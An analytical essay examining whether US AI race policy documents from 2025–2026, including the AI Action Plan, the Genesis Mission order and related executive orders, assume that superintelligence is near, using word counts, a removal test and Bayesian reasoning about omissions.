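# Does official United States AI race policy assume that superintelligence is near?

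## The question and how documents and conduct can answer it

The United States government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as an international race since the first week of Donald Trump's second term. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to maintain and extend American "dominance" in AI worldwide, for the sake of a competitive economy, the country's security and human flourishing. An Action Plan and several more orders followed over the next twenty months, and most of them also used the language of racing and winning.

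Executives and researchers at the leading AI companies have forecast that machines far more able than any human may arrive within a few years. Washington may be racing because it expects such machines. But governments have long competed over new technologies for trade, arms and prestige, and AI already gives them plenty of such reasons. The motive matters because it affects what a government should do if the forecast changes. If the forecast slipped by twenty years, a government that had planned around it ought to change course, while one that wanted markets and military strength could carry on much as before.

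### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. These definitions are slightly tighter and more useful than those in popular accounts, which usually rank AI in stages. *'AI is like fake news'*, in Business Today, for example, starts with narrow AI, meaning today's single-task systems, followed by AGI, which is equivalent to a human, and then superintelligence, a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain. "Single-task" describes current AI badly, since one chatbot can translate a contract, write a program and explain a proof. Definitions of AGI also vary a good deal on which work counts and how well the machine must do it, so two people who both predict AGI by 2029 may have different machines in mind.

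Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it is superintelligent. Trump's preamble to the July 2025 Action Plan comes close to this sense. As Carvao (2025) quotes it, the preamble lists AI among "transformative technologies" in which breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" and create entirely new industries. A person can believe all of that without having an opinion on superintelligence.

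Federal law uses a much wider category than any of these. Under the statutory definition that Trump adopted in Executive Order 14179, AI is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This covers both a program that suggests films and a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. When an official text refers to dominance in "AI", readers therefore can't tell from the legal definition which systems the drafters had in mind.

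On 29 September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI in general with Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), points out that the order changes the terminology but not the legal scope, so the official term now covers even ordinary AI such as a film recommender. The phrase already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the order. The question of what the race policy assumes concerns only that technical meaning, written here as one word in lower case.

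### From a forecast to a race

Someone who expects superintelligence soon can get from that forecast to a race in three steps:

1. Superintelligence, or AGI that leads quickly to it, is likely within a few years.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower or dictate to all rivals.
3. So the country must race to have it first.

The superintelligence premise is the forecast in step 1 together with the view that the government should base its policy on that forecast. How near superintelligence is greatly affects which policies make sense. If it were forty years off, the government could respond to the same worry about rivals with good schools and patient basic research, without rushing.

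The usual argument for step 2 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, so progress accelerates. Suppose one country leads another by six months when this begins, and its systems then speed up research tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. Skeptics can answer that the follower may steal the leader's models, and that factories and ships take time to build however clever their designer is. On that view, the leader's advantage is large but temporary, and not decisive.

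A government could believe that superintelligence is near and would give a decisive advantage, and still decline to race. The case for racing also depends on a rival being close enough to win, on racing improving one's own chances more than it speeds everyone up, and on the builders of a superintelligence being able to control it. Someone who doubts that they can will take the same forecast as a reason to slow down or to seek an agreement with the rival.

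A government can also race without assuming that superintelligence is near. On the ordinary-competition reading, the race is about markets, jobs, standards, military strength and prestige, as in earlier contests over technology. The argument starts from AI's present usefulness to companies and armies and does not depend on superintelligence. The country whose firms lead will sell the systems, write the standards that others build to and equip its forces first, so a government races to keep a rival from gaining these advantages.

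Much official language fits this reading easily. The government's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, promises the same three benefits from victory as Executive Order 14179. In Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described a race with adversaries for "supremacy" in a technological revolution still in its "earliest days." He complained that a patchwork of 50 state regulatory regimes stood in the way and weighed most on start-ups. That complaint would make sense for a firm that sells photo-editing software. Mike Wirth, the head of the oil company Chevron, gave perhaps the plainest version of this reading when he welcomed the Action Plan. In a statement preserved by The American Presidency Project, he placed AI in a line of industrial eras, "from steel to energy", in which America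 had triumphed.

The two arguments describe different kinds of race. If superintelligence confers a decisive advantage, the race has a finish line, and second place may be worth nothing. Ordinary competition has no finish line, so the second-largest aircraft maker still sells aircraft, and the leader in one decade can lose its lead in the next. Because "race" can mean either kind, the word alone is little evidence that a government expects superintelligence. Heavy spending and hurry don't settle the question either, because a government that expects only transformative AI, on the scale of a second Industrial Revolution, also has good reason for both.

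### Three ways for a policy to rest on a premise

A claim that the race policy "rests on" near superintelligence could mean that the text states the premise, that the measures make sense only if the premise is true, or that the people who made the policy believe it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a town might build a sea wall under a council resolution that mentions only repairing storm damage. The wall is two meters higher than any storm on record would require, which makes sense only if the sea is going to rise. The engineer who chose the height believes it will, while the mayor who signed the contract wanted construction jobs. The wall therefore rests on a forecast of rising seas in its design and partly in its makers' beliefs, but not in the text of the resolution.

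The text is the easiest of these to check, though strong language can mislead. In Executive Order 14363, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. This compares two efforts but does not forecast what AI will be able to do. Showing that the text states the superintelligence premise requires finding such a forecast in it.

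Policy measures take more judgment to interpret. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. He also told them to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. These steps prepare for formidable AI, but not necessarily for superintelligence. A model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software is reason enough for such a process, even if it never surpasses humans at anything else.

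Belief is the hardest to establish, partly because a policy has many makers. In Executive Order 14179, Trump assigned the Action Plan to his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. He told them to coordinate with the White House officials for economic policy, domestic policy and the budget, and with the heads of any agencies they thought relevant. Some of these people may have expected superintelligence within the decade and others may have thought the idea silly, but they could have agreed on a plan without settling the question. Interviews and speeches help, but an official can profess a belief to win support, or keep quiet about one he holds.

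### The removal test

One can test whether a policy measure depends on the premise that superintelligence is near by asking whether the measure would still be justified without that premise. If the other reasons for it suffice, the measure does not depend on the premise, whatever the officials behind it may privately believe.

Faster permits for power plants are an easy first case. Data centers house compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and compute needs a great deal of electricity. In the Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration proposed exempting more data-center projects from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The administration also proposed extending an existing fast-track process to data centers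 and the energy projects that supply them, loosening rules under the clean air and clean water laws, and opening federal land to data centers and their power plants.

Even if superintelligence is a century away or never comes, data centers still need power to run the services that people already pay for. The Plan attributes the growing load on the grid to electrification as well as to AI. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, and it calls for a reliable and affordable supply for all Americans. An administration could defend faster permits on these grounds without assuming that superintelligence is near. Wirth, whose company sells energy, praised them as support for the economy and national security.

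A government that expected superintelligence in three years would also want electricity, and would probably want it more than a government that did not. Both would speed up the permits, so an observer cannot infer from the permits whether the government expects superintelligence soon.

The details of a measure can sometimes help show whether it assumes that superintelligence is near, even when the measure as a whole cannot. If the government itself paid for far more power plants than today's AI business could need, ordinary demand might justify some of them, but the excess would need another explanation. Timing can also help. The Plan recommends keeping existing plants open and using backup generators, which could help within months, but it also recommends nuclear fusion, which has yet to supply a commercial grid. A planner with only a few years to spare would have little use for fusion,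 so its inclusion is mild evidence of ordinary long-term energy policy. The evidence is only mild because a list as broad as the Plan's could include items that different contributors wanted for different reasons.

One weakness of the test is that governments do things that no premise justifies. A measure that fails the test may depend on a belief that superintelligence is near, but it may also be a favor to an industry, a bid for prestige or a mistake. Failure is therefore only a reason to investigate motives.

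The other weakness concerns hedges, which are measures taken to prepare for something that may not happen, as when a household buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Roughly, a hedge is worth buying when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss the hedge would prevent, exceeds the hedge's cost. For example, a precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $200 billion loss is worth buying at any probability above half a percent (both sums are made up). Such a precaution still makes sense if one deletes the claim that superintelligence is *likely*, and stops making sense only if one also deletes the claim that it is *possible*. For precautions, one therefore has to ask how probable the event must be before the measure makes sense. If the answer is low, the government may be insuring itself against something it does not expect.

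### What silence is worth

If a government published a plan for winning the AI race that never mentioned AGI, the omission would not prove that nobody in charge takes AGI seriously. A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why.

Say that a government engaged in ordinary competition would leave AGI out of its plan with probability 0.9. It has no particular reason to bring the subject up. Say that a government which held the superintelligence premise would leave it out with probability 0.5, because it might not want to frighten voters or alert rivals, or because its officials could not agree on the wording. Before reading the plan, an observer thinks the two equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, tells the observer to multiply those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

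new odds = 1 × (0.9 / 0.5) = 1.8

The odds are now 1.8 to 1 in favor of ordinary competition, a modest rise in probability from 50 percent to about 64 percent.

On the same numbers, a government that holds the premise would discuss AGI in its plan with probability 0.5, and an ordinary competitor would do so with probability 0.1. A mention of AGI would therefore have moved the odds to 5 to 1 in favor of the premise, or about 83 percent. A clear statement is much stronger evidence than an omission, provided that people without the belief would seldom make it. That condition no longer holds for one phrase. Under the order of September 2026, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "AI", so the phrase is no evidence of what the writer expects.

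If five documents omit the subject and each omission is a separate piece of evidence, multiplying them together would take the odds to almost 19 to 1. But omissions in documents that pass through the same few offices are hardly separate evidence. If a single early decision to avoid the subject explains all five, the odds are only 1.8 to 1. The true figure would normally fall somewhere between.

The weight of an omission also depends on the type of document. There is little reason to discuss the long-term course of AI in an order about state regulation, but strong reason to do so in an intelligence assessment of the coming decade. A government that assumed superintelligence was near might leave AGI out of such an assessment only one time in ten. Leaving it out would move even odds to 9 to 1 against the government holding that assumption.

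A government's actions can be stronger evidence of its beliefs than its statements or its silence when those actions risk or sacrifice something substantial. The most useful evidence comes from actions that a government would regret if its supposed belief were false, or would never take if it held that belief. Selling a rival the most advanced chips may be one such action, because it brings in revenue if the race is for markets but could lose the race if it is for superintelligence. A speech is weaker evidence because it risks little in either case.

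The table lists the main policy documents in order of date.

| Date | Document | Content | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Makes global AI dominance national policy and calls for an action plan within 180 days | Federal Register |
| 23 July 2025 | *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* | Recommends federal action on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security | AGORA |
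| 24 November 2025 | Executive Order 14363 | Launches the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI | Federal Register |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and seeks a single national framework | Federal Register |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Strengthens cyber defense and sets up voluntary early government access to frontier models | Federal Register |
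| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Makes "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI, with the legal definition unchanged | White House |

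## What the 2025 policy texts say

Of these documents, the Action Plan of July 2025 would be the most natural place for a forecast of superintelligence, because the administration uses it to explain at length why and how it wants to win the race. Three of the president's officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, national security adviser.

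### A count of the words

The table shows how often eight terms appear in *America's AI Action Plan*, counted by hand from the introduction to the last recommendation. The count includes headings and proper names but excludes the opening quotation from Trump, the table of contents and the footnotes.

| Term | Count | Where the drafters use it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, or artificial general intelligence | 0 | Nowhere |
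| Superintelligence | 0 | Nowhere |
| Frontier | 12 | Eleven times about AI, once about new energy sources |
| Dominance | 6 | Five times about AI, once in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council |
| China | 2 | Once about models from China, once about its power grid |
| Adversary, adversaries | 14 | Ten times in the part on diplomacy and security |
| Worker, workers | 15 | Ten times in the section on American workers |
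| Energy | 14 | Ten times in the part on infrastructure |

The closest the drafters come to AGI is "frontier", a word that would apply equally well to the best models if progress stopped tomorrow.

The low count for China is a little surprising. On the legal site Lawfare, Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the policy as a race with China, and that is a fair inference. But the drafters mostly write of unnamed "adversaries" and "rivals", and one of their two references to China by name is about electricity. ("Chinese" appears three more times.)

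A count like this shows what the drafters chose to discuss, but they could have assumed something without naming it, so their reasons matter more than the words they used.

### Why the drafters want to win

*America's AI Action Plan* opens by arguing that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here includes chips, models, applications and the customers who use them. Someone who expected a decisive strategic advantage would care more about who has the strongest single system, even if few people used it. A later official page, *AI Action Plan*, repeats the claim but changes "military" benefits to "security" ones.

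The drafters then compare the contest to the space race. The American Moon landing more or less ended that race, but winning it didn't let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which went on to launch space stations. That kind of victory fits a race for prestige and technical leadership better than a race for superintelligence.

The first of the Plan's three pillars is innovation. It begins by saying that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, which someone who believed superintelligence was near would also put first. But the Plan then argues that the present bottleneck is less a lack of capable models than slow adoption by large organizations, particularly in fields such as healthcare. Slow adoption in hospitals would be a minor worry if the next few generations of models were going to decide the contest. The Plan calls for a "try-first" culture across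 American industry, and the administration's summary page, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that "it is the uses of technology" that create growth and jobs.

The second pillar of America's AI Action Plan, on infrastructure, groups AI with the "general-purpose technologies of the past", which also needed new factories and new sources of power. Its aims for chip manufacturing are the usual ones of industrial policy. The plan calls for manufacturing to return to the United States because that would bring thousands of well-paid jobs and protect supply chains from foreign rivals. It also asks the office that runs the chip subsidies to secure a strong return for the taxpayer.

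The third pillar of America's AI Action Plan is mainly about foreign customers. The plan calls for selling American chips, models and software to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", on the grounds that countries that cannot buy from the United States will buy from its rivals. But it would keep compute from adversaries. It suggests using location checks to find out whether advanced chips have ended up in countries of concern, and extending export controls from the main chipmaking machines to their component parts.

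America's AI Action Plan justifies export controls on advanced chips on the grounds that advanced compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities". A government that expected superintelligence soon would badly want these controls, but they also make sense without that expectation, because armies already have uses for such chips.

### The passages closest to the superintelligence premise

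Some of the Plan looks further ahead. Its boldest passage promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Taken literally, this goes beyond the definition of transformative AI, which requires only one change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The passage's examples are more modest. They include new drugs and materials, new kinds of art, and the reading of ancient scrolls once thought unreadable, which researchers had already begun to do with machine learning before the Plan appeared. People also remain in charge of the work in these examples, since AI "will enable Americans to discover" the new materials.

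In the introduction, the drafters also make a forecast that conflicts with near-term AGI: AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". A machine that matched people across most intellectual work could replace a great many of them. The forecast may be meant to calm voters, and the drafters also propose retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. They predict that AI will transform how people work in every industry and occupation, but not that it will end human work. Overall, these statements about labor suggest that the drafters were not assuming superintelligence is near.

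In its section on science, America's AI Action Plan says that general-purpose models show promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. It does not mention recursive self-improvement, which would be a special case of this with AI as the field of research. The plan stresses that predictions from AI are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments, and it recommends automated laboratories. Skeptics of a sudden takeoff make much the same point about physical bottlenecks. That point has less force for AI research, where most experiments run on computers, but the plan does not discuss whether it applies there.

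The section on frontier models is more alarming. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It adds that the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. If a rival will soon match America's best models, the American lead is short and does not widen by itself, which is close to the opposite of a decisive advantage.

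America's AI Action Plan also says that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier systems well. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. People who fear losing control of a superintelligence start from the same observation, but the plan draws the narrower conclusion that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake".

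Perhaps the clearest reference to much more powerful AI is in a passage on secure data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. The Plan expects these agencies to use AI with highly sensitive data, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". Throughout, the Plan tends to say that benefits *will* come and that great new powers and dangers *may*. This wording suits a possibility worth preparing for, but someone who thought superintelligence likely within a few years would have reason to write more firmly.

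### Five recommendations under the removal test

The five recommendations below include those that seem most likely to fail the removal test.

**Intelligence on foreign frontier projects.** The Plan recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and several other bodies collect and share intelligence on foreign AI projects that may affect national security. A government that feared a rival's decisive advantage would need this more than almost anything else in the Plan. But governments also spy on foreign missile and submarine programs without expecting any of them to give a rival a decisive advantage, so the recommendation doesn't require a belief that superintelligence is near. Oddly, it is the last item in a section on getting businesses and agencies to use AI, after proposals for measuring productivity and comparing how far different countries' security services have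 adopted AI. A plan written for a race to superintelligence would presumably have given it more space, unless the government was being discreet.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, would work with developers to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks. A model that helps a small group make a pathogen is dangerous even if it is poor at everything else, so the tests make sense even if superintelligence is not near. They also provide a hedge at little extra cost, since the same testers would be among the first to notice if models became much stronger than expected.

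**Research on interpretability, control and robustness.** The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology, would start a program to study how models arrive at their outputs (interpretability), how to keep systems within set limits (control), and how to make them withstand inputs designed to fool them (robustness). The need to trust ordinary military AI, such as a targeting system, is reason enough to want this research. The premise that superintelligence is near would justify a much larger effort, with a budget and a deadline. The proposal sets neither, and one of the two other proposals on the subject is a hackathon, a short event at which university researchers would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

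A new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor would study how AI affects jobs and plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". Ordinary automation is enough to justify the study. The range of scenarios is a hedge. If wide enough, it could presumably include AGI, but its limits aren't stated.

The policy recommends support for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and modify them. The reasons given are that start-ups can avoid depending on one supplier, companies can keep sensitive data in-house, and American models might become a global standard. These are ordinary competitive reasons, so the recommendation makes sense even if superintelligence is not near.

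The AI Action Plan's recommendation to encourage open-weight models would look reckless if superintelligence were near and its first owner would gain a decisive advantage. Publishing the weights of the strongest American models would then hand that advantage to every rival with enough chips to run them. The plan does leave the choice between open and closed release to developers, who could keep their strongest models closed, and the government could change its mind later. Even so, the plan discusses the "geostrategic value" of open models without mentioning that rivals can download them too, an omission that is hard to imagine if the superintelligence premise had been a central concern in drafting it.

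All five recommendations pass, so nobody has to expect superintelligence soon in order to defend them.

### The executive orders

The orders are shorter than the Plan and give even less sign of assuming that superintelligence is near. In Executive Order 14179, Trump credited past American success in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He called for the Action Plan, but mostly used the order to undo President Biden's AI policies. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's main AI order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance. These instructions don't show that he expected superintelligence soon, because a government that simply disliked regulation would give them too.

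The statutory definition of AI that Trump adopted there, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* in the legal database Counsel Stack. Congress passed this very broad definition about two years before ChatGPT's release.

Trump signed three more orders on the day the Plan appeared:

- In Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), he offered faster permits and financial support for large data centers. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Trump described all this as an industrial plan, in service of a "golden age for American manufacturing". One provision has agencies consult on the effects on endangered species of ten years of construction at a time.
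- In Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he dealt with political bias in the models that agencies buy. AI appears there as something that helps Americans of all ages to learn skills and find information. According to the explainer *AI Meets DEI*, the order does speak of an "existential threat", but the threat is from diversity, equity and inclusion programs and the potential victim is "reliable AI".
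- In Executive Order 14320, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he set up a program to sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. He gave schools, hospitals and farms as examples of places that might use them. AI, he wrote, would define growth, security and competitiveness "for decades to come".

The removal test is easy to apply to all three, because companies already want data centers and foreign customers, and politicians have argued about bias in much simpler technologies. The phrase "for decades to come" is also a small clue, because it describes a long contest over markets and standards. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 would have little idea what would define competitiveness in 2045. But it is a stock phrase, so it deserves little weight.

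Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, is about state AI laws and does not define AI. His main example of a bad law is a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. He told the Department of Commerce to list the most burdensome state laws and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that have them. His proposed national standard would still let states pass otherwise lawful rules on child safety and on their own use of AI. Neither his complaint about bias nor his complaint about 50 sets of state rules depends on AI improving further.

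### The National Security Strategy and a baseline from 2024

The administration's National Security Strategy, published in December 2025, sets out the president's view of the main threats and sources of power. It lists AI alongside other technologies and does not single out superintelligence. The administration wants American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to lead the world, and it counts AI among several technologies that will decide the future of military power. Someone who expected superintelligence to give a decisive advantage would not rank AI alongside quantum computing.

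Like the Action Plan, Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI focuses on frontier models rather than AGI. It defines them as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. Unlike the Plan, the memorandum also tells the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, to test for an early stage of recursive self-improvement by checking whether frontier models could automate the development of other dangerous models.

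The comparison makes the absence of these words from the Plan weaker evidence of what officials expected from AI. If officials under both presidents wrote about "frontier" AI when they discussed the most capable systems, they may have been following government drafting habits more than expressing a view of the future.

### The dispute over the silence

In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, published the same day as the Plan, Pethokoukis (2025) called the Plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the Plan's emphasis on building and competing, and agreed with the White House that detailed rules would be the wrong way to manage AI. But he argued that a strategy should also consider machines that might become smarter than their makers and act against their wishes. He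 pointed to proposals for new forms of deterrence between states and closer monitoring of frontier models.

The word count supports his point about the silence. He is also right that the Plan covers model testing and national security without addressing how to govern AGI. His description of the Plan as a "stab at geostrategic competitiveness policy" fits the reasons given in all three pillars. It fits the forward-looking passages less well, because tests for weapons risks and research on control are about more than competitiveness.

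*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also found the Plan's avoidance of AGI conspicuous, but reported that the Plan had pleased both AI safety groups and the investor Marc Andreessen. *Viewpoint* (2025), in the trade magazine Insurance Journal, objected that the Plan does not address how AGI and superintelligence would worsen the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why a model does what it does. The Plan does describe that problem, but only for existing systems.

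Kelly and Martin, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, argue that the Plan adds to the danger from AGI. They think there is a real chance that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and that governments should take precautions even though people disagree about how near it is. They may be right, but the Plan's effects don't show that it assumes AGI is near, because a government can speed up the arrival of AGI while thinking only of exports and jobs.

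The drafters' stated aim was to set goals for "near-term execution" by the federal government. That aim would justify leaving out superintelligence if it were distant, but if it is near, a near-term plan should address it. The aim therefore accounts for the omission only if the drafters did not believe superintelligence was near, or believed it and chose to keep it out of the text.

In a long review, *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the plan's substance far better than its rhetoric. He disliked the triumphant opening, in which victory brings only benefits ("Not can. Will."), and complained that it admits no possible downside. That is slightly unfair to the introduction as a whole, which on its second page calls for vigilance against misuse and theft of the technology and for monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks". But Mowshowitz is right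 that the plan never mentions a loss of human control over AI, or a threat to human survival, under any name.

He also makes two claims about what the silence means. The first is that it involves no contradiction, because AI could be as important as a new industrial revolution even if AGI never arrives. In that case, he says, the Plan would be even more relevant. His argument explains why grand language about revolutions does not establish that US policy assumes superintelligence is near, and he makes it despite taking superintelligence very seriously.

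The second claim is that the drafters were trying to prepare the country for AGI as well as they could "without explaining that" they were doing so. Some of the text supports this. Researchers worried about advanced AI use the terms "AI control" and "interpretability" for their work, so somebody involved in the drafting probably knew that work. The tests of frontier models and the intelligence on foreign projects would also be useful preparations, as would a proposal Mowshowitz singles out for praise, under which the military would arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

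But every one of those measures has an ordinary justification, and the drafters give one in nearly every case. The promise that AI will not replace workers and the support for open-weight models are also hard to reconcile with the view that the whole document is covert preparation for AGI. It seems more likely that some contributors had AGI in mind and got a few precautions into a plan that others wrote for ordinary reasons. Mowshowitz himself describes many of the precautions as helpful but weak. The proposals for secure AI would mostly have agencies refine existing frameworks and publish a standard, and he remarks that they might seem insufficient to people who think AGI is likely in 2028.

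## The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project comparison

The Action Plan recommended automated laboratories and better scientific data. Four months later, on 24 November 2025, Trump gave this work to the Department of Energy in Executive Order 14363. He told the department to build a national system for doing science with AI and named the effort the Genesis Mission. Most of the administration's AI policy removes obstacles for private companies, but here the government would build something itself, and Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission is therefore a likely place to find planning for superintelligence, if officials have done any.

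### What the order sets up

The department oversees 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the wartime bomb program. Between them they have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. In the text that the Federal Register printed, Trump told the energy secretary to join these resources into an "American Science and Security Platform", which would work roughly as follows:

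1. Supercomputers and secure cloud services supply the compute.
2. Researchers use federal datasets, along with computer-generated data, to train scientific foundation models, which are large models for a particular field such as materials or biology.
3. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use these models to search through possible designs and pick out the ones worth testing.
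4. Robotic laboratories run the tests, and the results help the agents choose the next ones.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" platform and says that research that once took years could now take weeks or months.

The order gave the energy secretary, Chris Wright, a brisk first year:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
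| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networking available |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review which laboratories can run experiments that AI directs |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president, and then every year |

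The challenges were to span six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. AI research is not on the list; AI is the tool scientists should use in those fields. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, made the same point in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, complaining that people discussing Genesis were sometimes "overly centric on the AI" and forgot that it was AI *for* something.

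Companies supply much of the mission's technology. Trump told the department to write standard agreements with outside partners, covering who owns inventions, how partners may use federal data and models, and how the department vets anyone who wants access. The partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). A scientist who logs in to the platform can pick one of several existing models and start work without going through procurement. The government is mainly a customer for the most advanced general AI, and the order does not direct the laboratories to build a general-purpose model that would compete with those of OpenAI or Google.

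Genesis easily passes the removal test. A tool that predicts which alloy will survive inside a reactor would be worth having even if superintelligence were a century away. The White House's justification doesn't depend on superintelligence either. The White House says that scientific progress has stalled since the 1990s even though budgets have soared, and that it now takes more researchers to produce the same output.

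### A target of 7 percent a year

Trump's order set no numerical target. The Department of Energy set one in its launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), promising to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". On the same day, the White House promised only to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research over that period. Gil has since applied the target to all American spending on research and development. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he told an audience in late 2026 that the goal was to double what the country gets for $1 trillion a year.

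If productivity doubles in ten years at a steady yearly growth rate *g*, then

(1 + *g*)^10 = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.072

or about 7 percent a year. Keeping that up for a decade would be a remarkable achievement, particularly if progress really has stalled. But it is a small number beside what people usually expect of superintelligence.

Doubling the productivity of American research in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year, which would make research about 23 percent more productive after three years. The rest of the doubling would take another seven years. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028, laboratories could spend those seven years running large numbers of machine researchers, each better than any living scientist. If those machines only tripled the output of research, the country would pass the target as soon as they were in general use. A planner in November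 2025 who expected superintelligence by then would more naturally have set a three-year goal, or a far larger one.

The target could be modest for ordinary reasons. Officials like goals they can meet, a decade is a conventional period for a research program, and nobody has said how to measure the "impact" of science. Gil has also offered a much larger number. According to Broadband Breakfast, in a talk at the American Enterprise Institute in February 2026 he foresaw a future in which AI could speed up research a hundredfold.

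Doubling and a hundredfold speedup are compatible if AI accelerates only part of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the time in a project goes on reading, calculating and designing, and the other half on experiments and trials that nobody can rush. If AI does the first half a hundred times faster, the project takes

0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505

of the time it used to, so research goes about twice as fast overall. The slow half sets the limit.

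A planner could accept this arithmetic and still expect superintelligence soon, but only by assuming that even superintelligence could not shorten the slow half, for example by designing quicker experiments or replacing trials with simulations. That planner would have much less reason to expect a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence. So the target is fairly good evidence that the people who chose it did not rely on the superintelligence premise. According to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*, Gil was still repeating the target at the end of 2026, after a year in which the best models had improved a great deal.

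### Measured against the Manhattan Project

Trump claimed only that the effort would match the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He also noted in the order that the project was a critical basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, which gave him a reason to mention it that is unrelated to the power of AI. Wright has also called AI a new Manhattan Project, and in the launch announcement he mentioned both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The comparison is therefore partly an expression of institutional pride. Still, urgency and ambition usually show in a program's budget, staff and methods, which are easy enough to compare.

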